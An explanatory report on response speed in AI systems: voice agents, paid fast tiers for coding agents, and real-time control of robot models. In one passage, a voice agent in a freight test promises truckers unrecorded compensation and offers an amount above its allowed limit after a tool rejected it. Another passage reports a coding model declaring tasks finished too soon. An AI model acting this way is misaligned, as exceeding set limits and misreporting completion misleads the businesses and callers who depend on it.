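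How much time a speech-to-speech model saves depends on the chain it replaces. In *Conversation Coach* (2026), a system for practising difficult workplace conversations, the median time to the first audio was 1.4 seconds with Amazon's Nova Sonic 2 and 4.2 seconds with a chain, though the chain played its characters more authentically. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* reported 702 milliseconds for a speech-to-speech model and 755 for a carefully tuned chain. In the freight test, GPT-Live's median was 2,445 milliseconds, 171 less than Pipecat's, a difference that could be due to chance.

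Popoca Moran and colleagues found that GPT-Live's result is slower than the 0.8 seconds OpenAI publishes because the two figures measure different things. The model started its answer about 800 milliseconds after the caller finished, according to its own timestamps. Roughly another 1,367 milliseconds passed in the network and inside OpenAI's service. Opening a connection to that service takes only about 42 milliseconds, and the researchers couldn't tell where the rest of the time was spent.

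In short test sessions with one-line instructions and no tools, the model began its answer when the caller stopped speaking or about 200 milliseconds earlier, depending on the type of connection. That is as quick as a person, but the caller still heard nothing for 1.2 to 1.3 seconds. At least in easy exchanges, the service around the model now causes more of the delay than the model does.

### Accuracy, control and cost

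A model that answers at once has little time to reason. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight, with a simulated customer on the line. GPT-5, which worked in text and reasoned before answering, completed 85% of them. Speech models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. With clean audio, the speech models came close to text models that don't reason first, so having less time to reason probably explains much of the gap with GPT-5.

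OpenAI's model was the fastest of the three, at 0.90 seconds, but it scored only 6% on ignoring sounds that needed no response, such as a cough or a remark to someone else. xAI's model completed the most tasks but also interrupted the most. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, but others have found a similar trade-off. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites EVA-Bench, another benchmark, where no system was good at both completing tasks and holding a conversation. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), speech models that responded within 1.5 seconds levelled off at about 10% accuracy on reasoning questions, compared with about 54% for the best text model.

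Those tests covered models older than GPT-Live, which avoids the problem by passing the reasoning to another model. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) says that GPT-Live ranks first on a newer test in the same series as *τ-Voice* when GPT-6 Astra does the reasoning.

The handover makes the conversation harder to control, because the fast model may say something before the slow one has confirmed it. In the freight test, GPT-Live started speaking before the result arrived in 65% of its price and compensation checks. In 61 of 77 calls it promised the trucker compensation that the system had not recorded, compared with 16 calls for Pipecat and 20 for LiveKit. In one call it offered 24,000 pesos, although the limit was 21,000 and the pricing tool had rejected the amounts it tried.

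Customers can also change their minds while the slow model is working, so *Jarvis* (2026) gives every task a version number and discards results from outdated versions. It counts an answer as delivered only after the user's device has played all of it.

The chains were less reliable than GPT-Live in other ways. Pipecat and LiveKit got about 13% of spoken amounts wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. When the trucker corrected "eighteen thousand" to "eighteen thousand five hundred", the speech recogniser usually dropped the correction, so it didn't reach the language model.

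The chains also mistook "ok" or "uh-huh", which listeners say to show that they are following, for an answer. In one call, the trucker wanted 18,000 pesos and said "ok" just as the agent began to make an offer, and Pipecat recorded a deal at 16,500. In a test of interruptions with 15 calls per system, an "ok" spoken over the agent closed a deal three times with Pipecat, twice with LiveKit and never with GPT-Live.

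Those counts are small, all the lines came from one speaker with a headset, and each framework ran with its default settings. Developers can repair a chain by changing the recogniser or by making the agent read every amount back, but GPT-Live has no separate recogniser or turn detector for them to adjust. They can still add checks outside it, and Popoca Moran and colleagues recommend that the software block a deal from being recorded until the caller has heard the final amount and clearly accepted it.

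Speech-to-speech models don't have to be expensive. OpenAI's product page *GPT-Live 1* lists a price of $0.05 per minute, billed by the second, with the slower model and any tools charged separately. A five-minute call costs 25 cents before those extras. Shortening each of 20 replies by one second would save less than two cents, so the reason for making replies faster has to be how callers react to the wait.

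### Talking to agents that take 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) tested those reactions in virtual reality. The 54 participants, recruited at a university and with an average age of 22, returned a shirt to a shop, checked into a hotel and visited a museum. Each person spoke freely with nine animated characters run by a language model. The characters replied after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, some stood still, some showed a spinning icon with a processing sound, and others made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see..."

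When nothing filled the wait, the characters seemed slower at each longer delay. Compared with a delay of 1.5 seconds, a delay of 6.5 seconds also made people feel less engaged and more awkward, rate the character as less competent, and become less willing to talk to it again. After allowing for the other factors, delay accounted for about 42% of the variation in ratings of the characters' speed, 11% for engagement, and about 7% for both competence and willingness to talk again. Of the 54 people, 31 chose a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one of the slowest as their least favourite.

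The researchers conclude that waits above four seconds harm the experience, but their data don't establish a threshold there. When the wait rose from 1.5 to 4.0 seconds, only the ratings of speed fell significantly, and from 4.0 to 6.5 seconds, only the ratings of speed and engagement did. These results would also fit a steady decline across the whole range, if the drop in each half was too small to detect with 54 people.

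The spoken fillers and gestures made characters seem quicker at delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, but not at 1.5. They did not significantly improve engagement, competence or willingness to return. The icon and sound did not detectably improve any rating. At the end, 35 participants ranked the natural fillers first for future use, and people were more willing to use the slowest characters with fillers than without. They answered these questions after watching a video that pointed out the fillers, which may have influenced their answers.

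A phone agent faces harder conditions than these characters did. Participants used a button to control the microphone, so the characters never had to guess when a turn was over. A caller also can't see a thinking gesture. Participants were paid $10 for the session, whereas an impatient caller can hang up. In the freight test, the typical wait was well under four seconds, but the slowest 5% of replies took more than 4.5 seconds with every system. A caller who hears 20 replies would wait that long about once.

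GPT-Live already uses fillers such as "let me check". Its first sound came 471 milliseconds before Pipecat's, but its answers did not reliably come sooner. The earlier sound may make GPT-Live seem faster, but Maslych and colleagues did not test delays between 1.5 and 4 seconds, the range in which most of GPT-Live's replies fall.

### What companies report from real calls

The best evidence on the value of speed would be data linking response times on real calls to hang-ups, transfers to human staff, completed orders and cost per call, which OpenAI's announcements do not include. The company says that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, but this figure does not show how much of that use depends on speed.

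The seller also chose which customer results to quote for GPT-Live. Yelp, whose phone agent takes restaurant reservations and food orders, reports "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" but gives no figures. Another customer removed 23,000 lines of code when it replaced its chained system, which saved engineering work. Both companies replaced their whole voice system, so even a measured improvement in completed calls could have come from better speech recognition or smoother turn-taking as easily as from shorter waits.

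Speak, a language-learning company, says that GPT-Live interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems because it gave them more time to think before the tutor responded. An assistant that waits longer is better for someone searching for a word in a foreign language.

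## Programming tools: what faster output is worth

Programmers use language models in two main ways, with very different deadlines. An inline completion tool has to suggest the next few words or lines of code before the programmer types them. A coding agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and spends minutes or hours reading files, changing them and running tests. Its work is usually still useful if it comes late, so its speed mostly affects whether the programmer waits or switches to something else.

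### Completing code as the programmer types

A completion tool sends the code around the cursor to a model and shows the suggestion in grey. The programmer accepts it with a single key or keeps typing. Someone who types 50 words a minute presses a key about every 240 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, a ten-token suggestion takes 200 milliseconds to generate, plus the wait for the first token, so it may arrive a keystroke or two late. The tool can still show the rest of the suggestion if those keystrokes match it, but otherwise has to discard it and start again. A suggestion of several lines, perhaps 60 tokens, takes 1.2 seconds to generate, or about five keystrokes.

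*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay et al., 2024) describes how Meta extended its internal coding tool, CodeCompose, from single-line to multi-line suggestions. The longer suggestions took much longer to generate, so the engineers changed how they ran the model and made multi-line suggestions 2.5 times faster. In experiments with tens of thousands of Meta's programmers, multi-line suggestions made up only 16% of the suggestions displayed but 42% of all the characters accepted. The share of keystrokes the tool saved rose from 9% to 17%.

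That gain came from longer suggestions and faster delivery together, so it doesn't measure the value of speed alone. The acceptance rate wouldn't either, because a faster tool shows more suggestions, including some that nobody wanted, and the rate can fall while people accept more code in total. A better test, modeled on the Google search experiments, would delay suggestions by 100 or 200 milliseconds for some randomly chosen programmers and count how much accepted code they keep.

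### Fast mode

Providers now sell speed for agents as a separate item. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that made the model write up to 2.5 times as fast, at six times the normal price. Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported that a million output tokens cost $150 instead of $25, and a million input tokens $30 instead of $5, with a 50% discount until 16 February. For prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, the output price rose to $225, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*.

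The premium soon fell. For fast mode on Opus 4.8, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard rate. On 30 July, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a Fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same terms, up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. By November, Anthropic also charged twice the standard rate for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists both models at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at standard speed, and $16 and $80 in fast mode. Fast output from Opus 5.5, a later model in the same line as Opus 4.6, costs $40 per million tokens, about a quarter of the Opus 4.6 price in February.

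"Up to 2.5 times" is a maximum, and OpenAI guaranteed much less. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* set a 99% target of more than 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 750 tokens per second is 14 times the standard speed, as OpenAI said of its Cerebras service, the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second, and 80 is only 1.5 times that. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, GPT-6 Astra has no speed guarantee. When a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may also run some requests at standard speed, for which it charges the standard price.

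Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of changes, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks. On company accounts, an owner has to switch fast mode on first. Subscribers pay for it separately, even if they have unused allowance on their plan, so most people see a bill for the extra speed, unlike with a search engine or a chat assistant.

### Ultrafast mode and the Cerebras chips

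OpenAI also sells a faster, more expensive tier called Ultrafast. In February 2026, OpenAI's first fast coding service on Cerebras chips used a smaller model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. Edwards (2026) reported in *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* that the model was about 15 times as fast as its predecessor. In August, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, a full-sized model, on the same hardware.

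*Cerebras涨超10%* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on CNBC, says OpenAI next chose Nvidia chips instead of Cerebras's for the Ultrafast version of GPT-6.1 Sol. Cerebras shares fell by 20% that week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by calling Cerebras a close partner, and the two companies still have a $10 billion contract for computing capacity until 2028. Analysts at Citi thought it was too early to draw strong conclusions from the choice, since they expect new models to start on a lab's in-house chips and move to outside hardware later.

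*How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) announced on 1 October that GPT-6 Astra was available at up to eight times its standard speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This was a smaller speedup than the 14 times of the August preview, but it applied to a stronger model, and any developer with access to the tier could use it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the launch of GPT-6.2 in November widened access again.

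Cerebras has run other companies' models at similar speeds. In May, VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reported 981 tokens per second for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That was 23 times the median speed among cloud providers and 6.7 times the speed of the fastest one using graphics chips. A month later, Xiaomi ran a different model of about the same size at more than 1,000 tokens per second on ordinary graphics chips, so specialised hardware may not keep its lead.

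Ultrafast costs six times the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists an introductory price of three times the standard rate until 28 February 2027, rising to six times on 1 March.

### What an hour of waiting costs

Suppose a programmer waits while an agent writes 10,000 tokens, as the 20-step agent in the first section did. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, this takes 200 seconds. Fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, takes 80 seconds. Ignoring the cost of input, those tokens cost $0.25 with Opus 4.6 at standard speed and $1.50 in fast mode. The extra $1.25 saved two minutes, or $37.50 per hour of waiting avoided. When the fast-mode price fell to twice the standard rate, the extra cost fell to $0.25, or $7.50 per hour.

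If the programmer would otherwise have sat and waited, an employer who pays $60 an hour would gain at either price, while one who pays $30 an hour would gain only at the later price.

The length of the answer makes no difference to this calculation, because the extra cost and the time saved both grow with the number of tokens:

price of an hour saved = 3,600 × s × P × (m − 1) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here s is the standard speed in tokens per second, P the standard price of one output token, m the price multiple and k the speed multiple. Each saved hour costs more when the standard speed is higher, because there is less waiting to remove. Edwards gives Opus 4.6's standard speed as 68.2 tokens per second, which would raise the two figures from $37.50 and $7.50 to about $51 and $10. Each saved hour also costs more when the speed falls below the advertised maximum. For GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million output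 tokens, an hour saved costs about $6.40 at the full 2.5 times the standard speed and $11.70 at the guaranteed 80 tokens per second.

The table applies the same method to GPT-6.2 Astra, using an assumed standard speed of 50 tokens per second and the multiples that OpenAI and Nvidia advertise. One of these, Nvidia's eightfold figure, was for GPT-6 Astra.

| Tier | Time to write 10,000 tokens | Output cost | Price of each further hour saved |
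|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 s | $0.40 | |
| Fast | 80 s | $0.80 | $12, compared with Standard |
| Ultrafast, until 28 February 2027 | 25 s | $1.20 | $26, compared with Fast |
| Ultrafast, from 1 March 2027 | 25 s | $2.40 | $105, compared with Fast |

Each step up in speed saves less time than the one before. From March, a customer who chooses Ultrafast over Fast mode will pay $2.40 instead of $0.80 to save another 55 seconds, which is about $105 per hour saved. Compared with Standard, Ultrafast will cost an average of $41 per hour saved.

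Input can easily double these figures, because fast mode also raises the price of everything the agent reads. If each of the 20 steps reads 50,000 tokens from the cache, the agent reads a million cached tokens in total. With GPT-6.2 Astra, these cost $0.40 at standard speed and $0.80 in Fast mode. That difference raises the total extra cost of Fast mode from $0.40 to $0.80, so an hour saved costs $24.

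Switching to fast mode partway through a conversation is worse still. Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so at the first switch the user pays the full fast price for the model to reread the whole conversation. With Fable 5.2, that is $3.20 for a conversation of 200,000 tokens, before the model writes anything.

### Waiting or switching to other work

If writing takes up 60% of an agent's task, making it 2.5 times faster makes the whole task about 1.56 times faster (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 2.5)). In the example, where writing takes 200 seconds, the whole task would take 333 seconds. Fast mode would cut that to 213 seconds, and ultrafast, at eight times the speed, would cut it to 158. Even if writing were instant, the rest of the task would take 133 seconds.

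Cerebras's own comparison with Claude Fable 5 fits this pattern. In that comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode produces output 11 times as fast as Fable 5. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the Ultrafast model finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, about seven times as long. The two models may have written different amounts to reach their answers, so time spent on other steps may explain only part of the gap between 11 times and seven.

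A programmer who waits for the agent benefits from every second saved, but one who starts another task in the meantime benefits much less, because the result may sit unread for a while anyway. Fast mode is therefore worth most when it makes the task short enough that the programmer doesn't switch. Jeffrey Wang, an OpenAI researcher whom Er quotes, says tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to turn to anything else. This is one remark from an employee of the company that sells the service, but the effect is plausible. If the old rule that attention wanders after about 10 seconds is right, cutting a wait from 333 seconds to 213 will rarely keep anyone at the screen, but cutting a short edit from 20 seconds to eight might.

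Instead of one fast agent, a programmer can run several slower ones. Three agents at 50 tokens per second write more in total than one at 125, and each token costs half as much. But the work has to divide into separate tasks, and the programmer has to keep track of all of them. Er recommends fast agents for the few problems that deserve full attention and standard agents, run in parallel, for routine tasks.

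Customers who can wait longer pay less. OpenAI discounts eligible background requests to GPT-6.2 Astra by 30% if it can take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. The 10,000 tokens would then cost $0.28 or $0.24 instead of $0.40. Paying for fast mode on an overnight job would be wasteful, because nobody would use the time it saved.

Asking the model to think less may save more time than any of these tiers. Willison tests new models by having them write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the picture cost 88.71 cents at the highest reasoning effort and 11.55 cents two levels lower. The request is short, so nearly all of the cost is for output. At $40 per million tokens, that is roughly 22,000 tokens at the highest effort and 2,900 at the lower one. At 50 tokens per second, the high-effort picture would take more than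 seven minutes and the low-effort one just under a minute. Fast mode would cut the seven minutes to about three but double the price. The cheaper picture had less detail, and one drawing is weak evidence about difficult code, but lowering the effort is worth trying before paying for speed.

Using a smaller model is another way to get answers sooner. OpenAI suggests that a programmer could use Sol to plan a change and Luna to write and test the code. But fixing the smaller model's mistakes may take more time than it saved. This can happen with the strongest models too. Keverenge reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too soon, although OpenAI believes some of them missed late improvements. An agent stuck in a loop also spends money faster in fast mode.

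Paying for faster output is easiest to justify when many people are waiting for the same answer. OpenAI says its engineers use Ultrafast during outages to read logs and find the cause. If six engineers are waiting, even a price of $105 per hour saved comes to less than $18 each, and the outage probably costs far more than their time. The trading firm Jane Street was one of the outside customers in the preview, and its John Crepezzi said the speed lets developers work in a more focused and productive way. Neither company has published figures on how much sooner outages ended or how much more code people finished.

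### When review sets the pace

Someone usually has to check an agent's code before it goes into a product. If checking one change takes 20 minutes, a programmer can approve at most three an hour, whether the agent writes each one in ten minutes or four. If the agent works while the programmer reviews its previous change, ten minutes is already fast enough, and a faster agent would only add to the changes waiting for review.

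Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much more code developers produce with AI and how much of the extra code reaches users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers whose firm had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

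The steady share of changes reversed is a good sign for quality, but with output doubled, the firm reversed about twice as many changes as before. The share also includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The order to double output is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. It gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, so part of the doubling may be the same work divided into more pieces.

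Somebody also has to review the extra requests. A developer who used to review five a week at half an hour each would now have ten, which would take five hours instead of two and a half unless the changes were smaller or the reviews less careful. Models can do some of the checking, but the developer then has to decide how far to trust one model's judgement of another's code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied finished software as well as coding activity. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of their study, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures apply to the same developers, 2.8 times the activity produced 1.3 times the releases, so each release took more than twice as much coding activity. Review, testing or unneeded code could account for some of the difference. A release can also contain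 more than it used to, which a count would miss. The downloads are harder to explain in these ways because they depend on whether people wanted the software.

Neither study compared a fast and a slow version of the same model, so the results don't separate the effect of speed from the effects of AI tools on cost and on what developers could do. A company could run that comparison fairly easily by giving fast mode to randomly chosen developers for a few months, at no charge to their teams, and counting the changes that passed review and stayed in the product. Providers record which speed each request used, so most of the data would already exist.

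## Robots: computing the next movement in time

A minute's delay doesn't change the code a model writes, but a robot command that arrives late may be wrong because the robot or the objects around it have moved.

A robot moves by repeating a control loop in which its sensors measure its position and surroundings, a program chooses a command, and the motors carry it out. A robot arm that runs this loop 50 times a second needs a command every 20 milliseconds. If the model that chooses the commands takes 100 milliseconds, the robot acts on measurements that are five cycles old. In that time, a small part on a conveyor belt moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 2 centimetres, enough for a gripper to miss it.

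Missing the deadline is worse for some robots than others. If each command is a target position for the joints, an arm that receives no new command can hold still. A robot that is balancing or catching something can't pause, because gravity keeps acting.

The large models that now control robots are called vision-language-action models. They turn camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "fold the shirt" into movements. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 open models on the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer that Nvidia makes for robots. Before optional tuning, the models took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds per call, so even the fastest missed a 20-millisecond deadline.

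The number of passes a model makes in sequence affected latency much more than its number of parameters, which explained only 9% of the variation. The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another. GR00T N1.7, a model of similar size, took 119 milliseconds. It starts from random numbers and refines a whole set of movements together in a few passes.

### Predicting a block of movements

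Most of these models use action chunking, which means they predict many commands in one call and the robot carries them out in sequence. The π0.5 model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence predicts 50 commands at a time, which cover one second of movement. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates that predicting 250 commands instead of 50 would lengthen a call to a similar model by only 11%, because most of the time is spent reading the model from memory.

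Xu and colleagues counted a model as fast enough if its time per call, divided by the number of commands the call produced, was below the 50 milliseconds between commands in a common robot simulator. Ten of the 19 configurations they tested passed. This is a generous test. A model that took two seconds to produce 50 commands would pass at 40 milliseconds each, but its robot would take at least two seconds to react to anything unexpected.

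Even a fast model reacts slowly when it issues commands in chunks. Physical Intelligence's robots usually carry out about 25 commands before moving to a new chunk. If a cup tips over just after the camera takes a picture, the model won't receive another picture for half a second, and its new commands arrive about 120 milliseconds after that. Replacing chunks more often shortens the reaction time, but it also gives the robot more chances to switch between conflicting plans.

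### Computing the next block while the robot moves

The simplest way to use chunks is for the robot to carry out 25 commands, then stop and wait for the next chunk. With a delay of about 90 milliseconds, the robot stands still roughly 15% of the time. Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025) explains that the pauses can also make the robot less precise, because the human demonstrations used in training don't contain them.

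The alternative is to compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two are hard to join. If the current chunk takes the arm over an obstacle and the next one takes it underneath, switching abruptly jerks the arm, and averaging the two paths may send it into the obstacle.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) solves this with a method called real-time chunking. Suppose the robot carries out six commands from the old chunk while the model computes a new one. The method fixes the first six commands of the new chunk to match those six. The next 19 overlap with the unused part of the old chunk, so the method pulls them towards the old plan, strongly at first and then less and less. The last 25 are new, and the model fills them in to continue smoothly from the rest, much as an image generator fills in a missing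 part of a picture.

The method needs no retraining and works with any model that generates movements by refining random numbers. But the extra calculations raise the model's running time from 76 to 97 milliseconds, which adds to the delay the method is meant to hide.

### Tests with 100 and 200 milliseconds of added delay

Black and colleagues tested the method on two-armed robots running π0.5. They compared it with stopping between chunks and with two ways of averaging overlapping chunks. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a pile of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. Each combination of task, method and delay had ten trials, 480 in total, which took 28 hours of robot time.

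The normal delay was between 110 and 140 milliseconds, and the researchers added 100 or 200 more. They measured speed as the share of the task completed divided by the time taken, so a robot that failed quickly scored low. With either added delay, both averaging methods shook the robot so violently that its protective stop cut in. The robot that paused between chunks got slower as the delay grew, while real-time chunking lost no measurable speed, even with a total delay of more than 300 milliseconds. Real-time chunking scored highest at every delay, but its lead was statistically significant only with added delay.

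Much of that lead comes from the pauses themselves. With 200 milliseconds of added delay, the pausing robot stands still for about 290 milliseconds after every half-second of movement. It therefore moves 63% of the time, compared with 85% without the added delay, which alone makes it about a quarter slower. But real-time chunking also finished steps sooner when the researchers subtracted the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. The two methods often reached similar final scores on tasks that allowed repeated attempts. Real-time chunking had a large advantage in lighting the candle, the only task that allowed only one attempt, and also did better at making the bed.

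A company ran these tests on its own method, with few trials per task. The objects also hardly moved unless the robot moved them, so a 300-millisecond-old picture of a shirt on a table was nearly as good as a new one. The tests are good evidence that the method joins chunks smoothly despite long delays, but they provide little evidence that a robot can react to a changing scene.

The company has since moved the extra work into training. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) trained the model to continue a chunk from a given start, with simulated delays of up to 200 milliseconds. In tests, the new version made espresso and built cardboard boxes about as well as the original, with a total delay of 108 milliseconds instead of 135.

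### Moving objects

*World Action Models in Real Time* (Motubrain Team, August 2026) reports a comparison that included a task with moving objects. The two-armed robot ran at ten commands a second, with a delay of eight commands, or 0.8 seconds. The table gives the average score out of 100 over five trials.

| Method | Picking objects off a conveyor | Putting a block into a slot | Putting food in a microwave |
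|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait for each chunk | 20 | 72.5 | 96 |
| Switch chunks abruptly | 20 | 40 | 44 |
| Average the finished chunks | 40 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Blend the chunks while computing the new one | 80 | 27.5 | 80 |
| Train the model to continue the old chunk | 96 | 70 | 96 |

Stopping to wait worked well when the objects stayed still, although the microwave task took 85 seconds, compared with 69 for the trained method. It failed on the conveyor because the objects kept moving while the robot stood still. Blending worked on the conveyor but was too imprecise for the slot. The original version of real-time chunking scored only 30 on the conveyor. Its extra calculations lengthened the delay, and on this robot it did not keep the new chunk close enough to the old one. With five trials per score, small differences such as 72.5 against 70 are not meaningful, but the gap between 20 and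 96 is hard to attribute to chance.

As delays grow, smooth joins stop making up for an old camera view. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) simulated delays of up to 20 commands with a small model, SmolVLA. The success rate fell from about 75% to 20% with the original real-time chunking, from about 60% to 25% with a version trained for delays of up to eight commands, and from about 70% to 58% with a method that adds a small correction model. The correction model adjusts every command using the latest camera image, so it deals with the old view as well as the join.

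Other researchers try to predict what the scene will look like when the new chunk starts. Predicting the robot's own position is fairly easy, since its next commands are known, but *EagleVLA* (2026) notes that this leaves out changes in the surroundings, so it adds a module to predict those too. None of these methods can predict that a person will suddenly reach into the robot's path. *Motubrain* warns that keeping the new chunk consistent with the old one is harmful in that case, and it leaves the problem open.

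### A slow model and a fast one

Another approach is to have a separate, smaller model handle quick reactions. The best-known example is Helix, announced by the American company Figure in February 2025 for its humanoid robots. Figure's *Helix* describes a model with 7 billion parameters that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. This model condenses the result into a list of numbers and passes it to a model with 80 million parameters, which controls the upper body 200 times a second.

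The fast model issues between 22 and 29 commands for each update from the slow one. It also receives the camera images directly, so it can follow a moving object between those updates. Figure trained the two models together with a time offset that matches the real delay between them, so that the fast model learns to work with slightly old instructions.

About a year later, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* announced a third model, with 10 million parameters, that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. In Figure's demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, with 61 actions and no human help. Figure reports only this one successful run and gives no failure rate. Neither announcement compares the design with a single model on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the robots' skill comes from running models at two or three speeds.

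The design's weakness is that the fast model has to stay small. If a situation changes in a way that only the large model can interpret, the robot still has to wait for the large model's response. The gain in speed may also be modest. Jiang and colleagues estimate that splitting a π0-type model this way on a Jetson Thor would raise its rate from 19 updates a second to between 25 and 28. Helix's fast model can reach 200 because it is much smaller.

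### On the robot or over the network

Figure runs its models on two small graphics chips inside the robot. Physical Intelligence ran its tests on a separate computer in the same building. Agouzoul used Jiang and colleagues' estimates to calculate how old the robot's view would be under each arrangement with π0 running at 50 commands a second.

| Where the model runs | Estimated delay | Whole commands missed |
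|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 0 |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| Data-centre chip nearby, over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| Distant cloud, over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

By these estimates, moving the model onto the robot usually makes it slower, because the onboard computer has about a twelfth of the memory bandwidth of an H100. Splitting the work between the robot and a server is often even slower, because the server has to send intermediate results over the network. One server can also serve several robots.

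The estimates assume nearly perfect software. Xu and colleagues found that π0.5 took 318 milliseconds on a real Jetson Thor with standard software. Specialised software and 4-bit parameters cut this to 44 milliseconds, but only two of the 18 models had such software. In Physical Intelligence's mobile robot, the wired network connection accounted for only 21 of the 139 milliseconds.

The better reason to run a model on board is that wireless connections fail. When the connection drops, a robot with part of a chunk left can keep moving for a few tenths of a second. After that it has to stop, and a walking robot has to keep its balance even when stopped. Running the model on board also means that private camera images from a home never have to leave the robot.

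### From laboratory tests to paid work

All the delay experiments took place in laboratories or simulators, but their methods have begun to reach commercial developers. Intel offers real-time chunking as a sample program in its robotics software. Chef Robotics' *Latency-Aware Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes how the company traced shaking between chunks to three sources of delay and corrected for them in training.

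In 2025, Figure called Helix ready for commercial use because it ran entirely on board the robot. Later results suggest that speed was not the main obstacle. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports the company's tests of Helix 2.5 on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. It completed 56% of the trials, while a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%.

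Factories are easier because a robot can repeat one task in one place. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) gives two results reported by PIABOT Robotics. The company's robot took as little as 12.9 seconds for a step in making seat belts, compared with about 18 for a worker. In another trial it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, which is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.13%, or three errors per shift.

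Such jobs are still a small part of the market. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled this year but that most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms.

For work with objects that stay still, reliability now seems to limit adoption more than model speed does. Speed remains a limit where objects or people move unpredictably. How much the cost of hardware limits adoption is harder to judge, because it depends on how much human help the robot needs. Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots are on trial in garment factories, reports a 97% success rate in separating pieces of one type of fabric and estimates that a robot pays for itself in about 18 months. At that rate, someone has to deal with 30 failures in every 1,000 pieces. If the estimate leaves out this work, and the work takes up a third of the labour the robot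 saves, the payback time rises to 27 months.

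## The GPT-5.6 price cuts of July 2026: how demand responds to cost

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen faster than almost any other price on record, yet the newest models often cost more than the ones they replace. People in the AI industry often claim that price cuts pay for themselves because customers use so much more. Large AI companies seldom change a model's price once it is on sale, but OpenAI cut the prices of two of its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, which provides a chance to check this claim.

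### What has become cheaper and what hasn't

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked how fast the price of matching older models' scores fell on six benchmarks. The rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell 40-fold a year. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it cost $37.50 per million tokens and answered 33% of those questions correctly. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53% correctly at $0.12 per million tokens. The fastest falls came in the last year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

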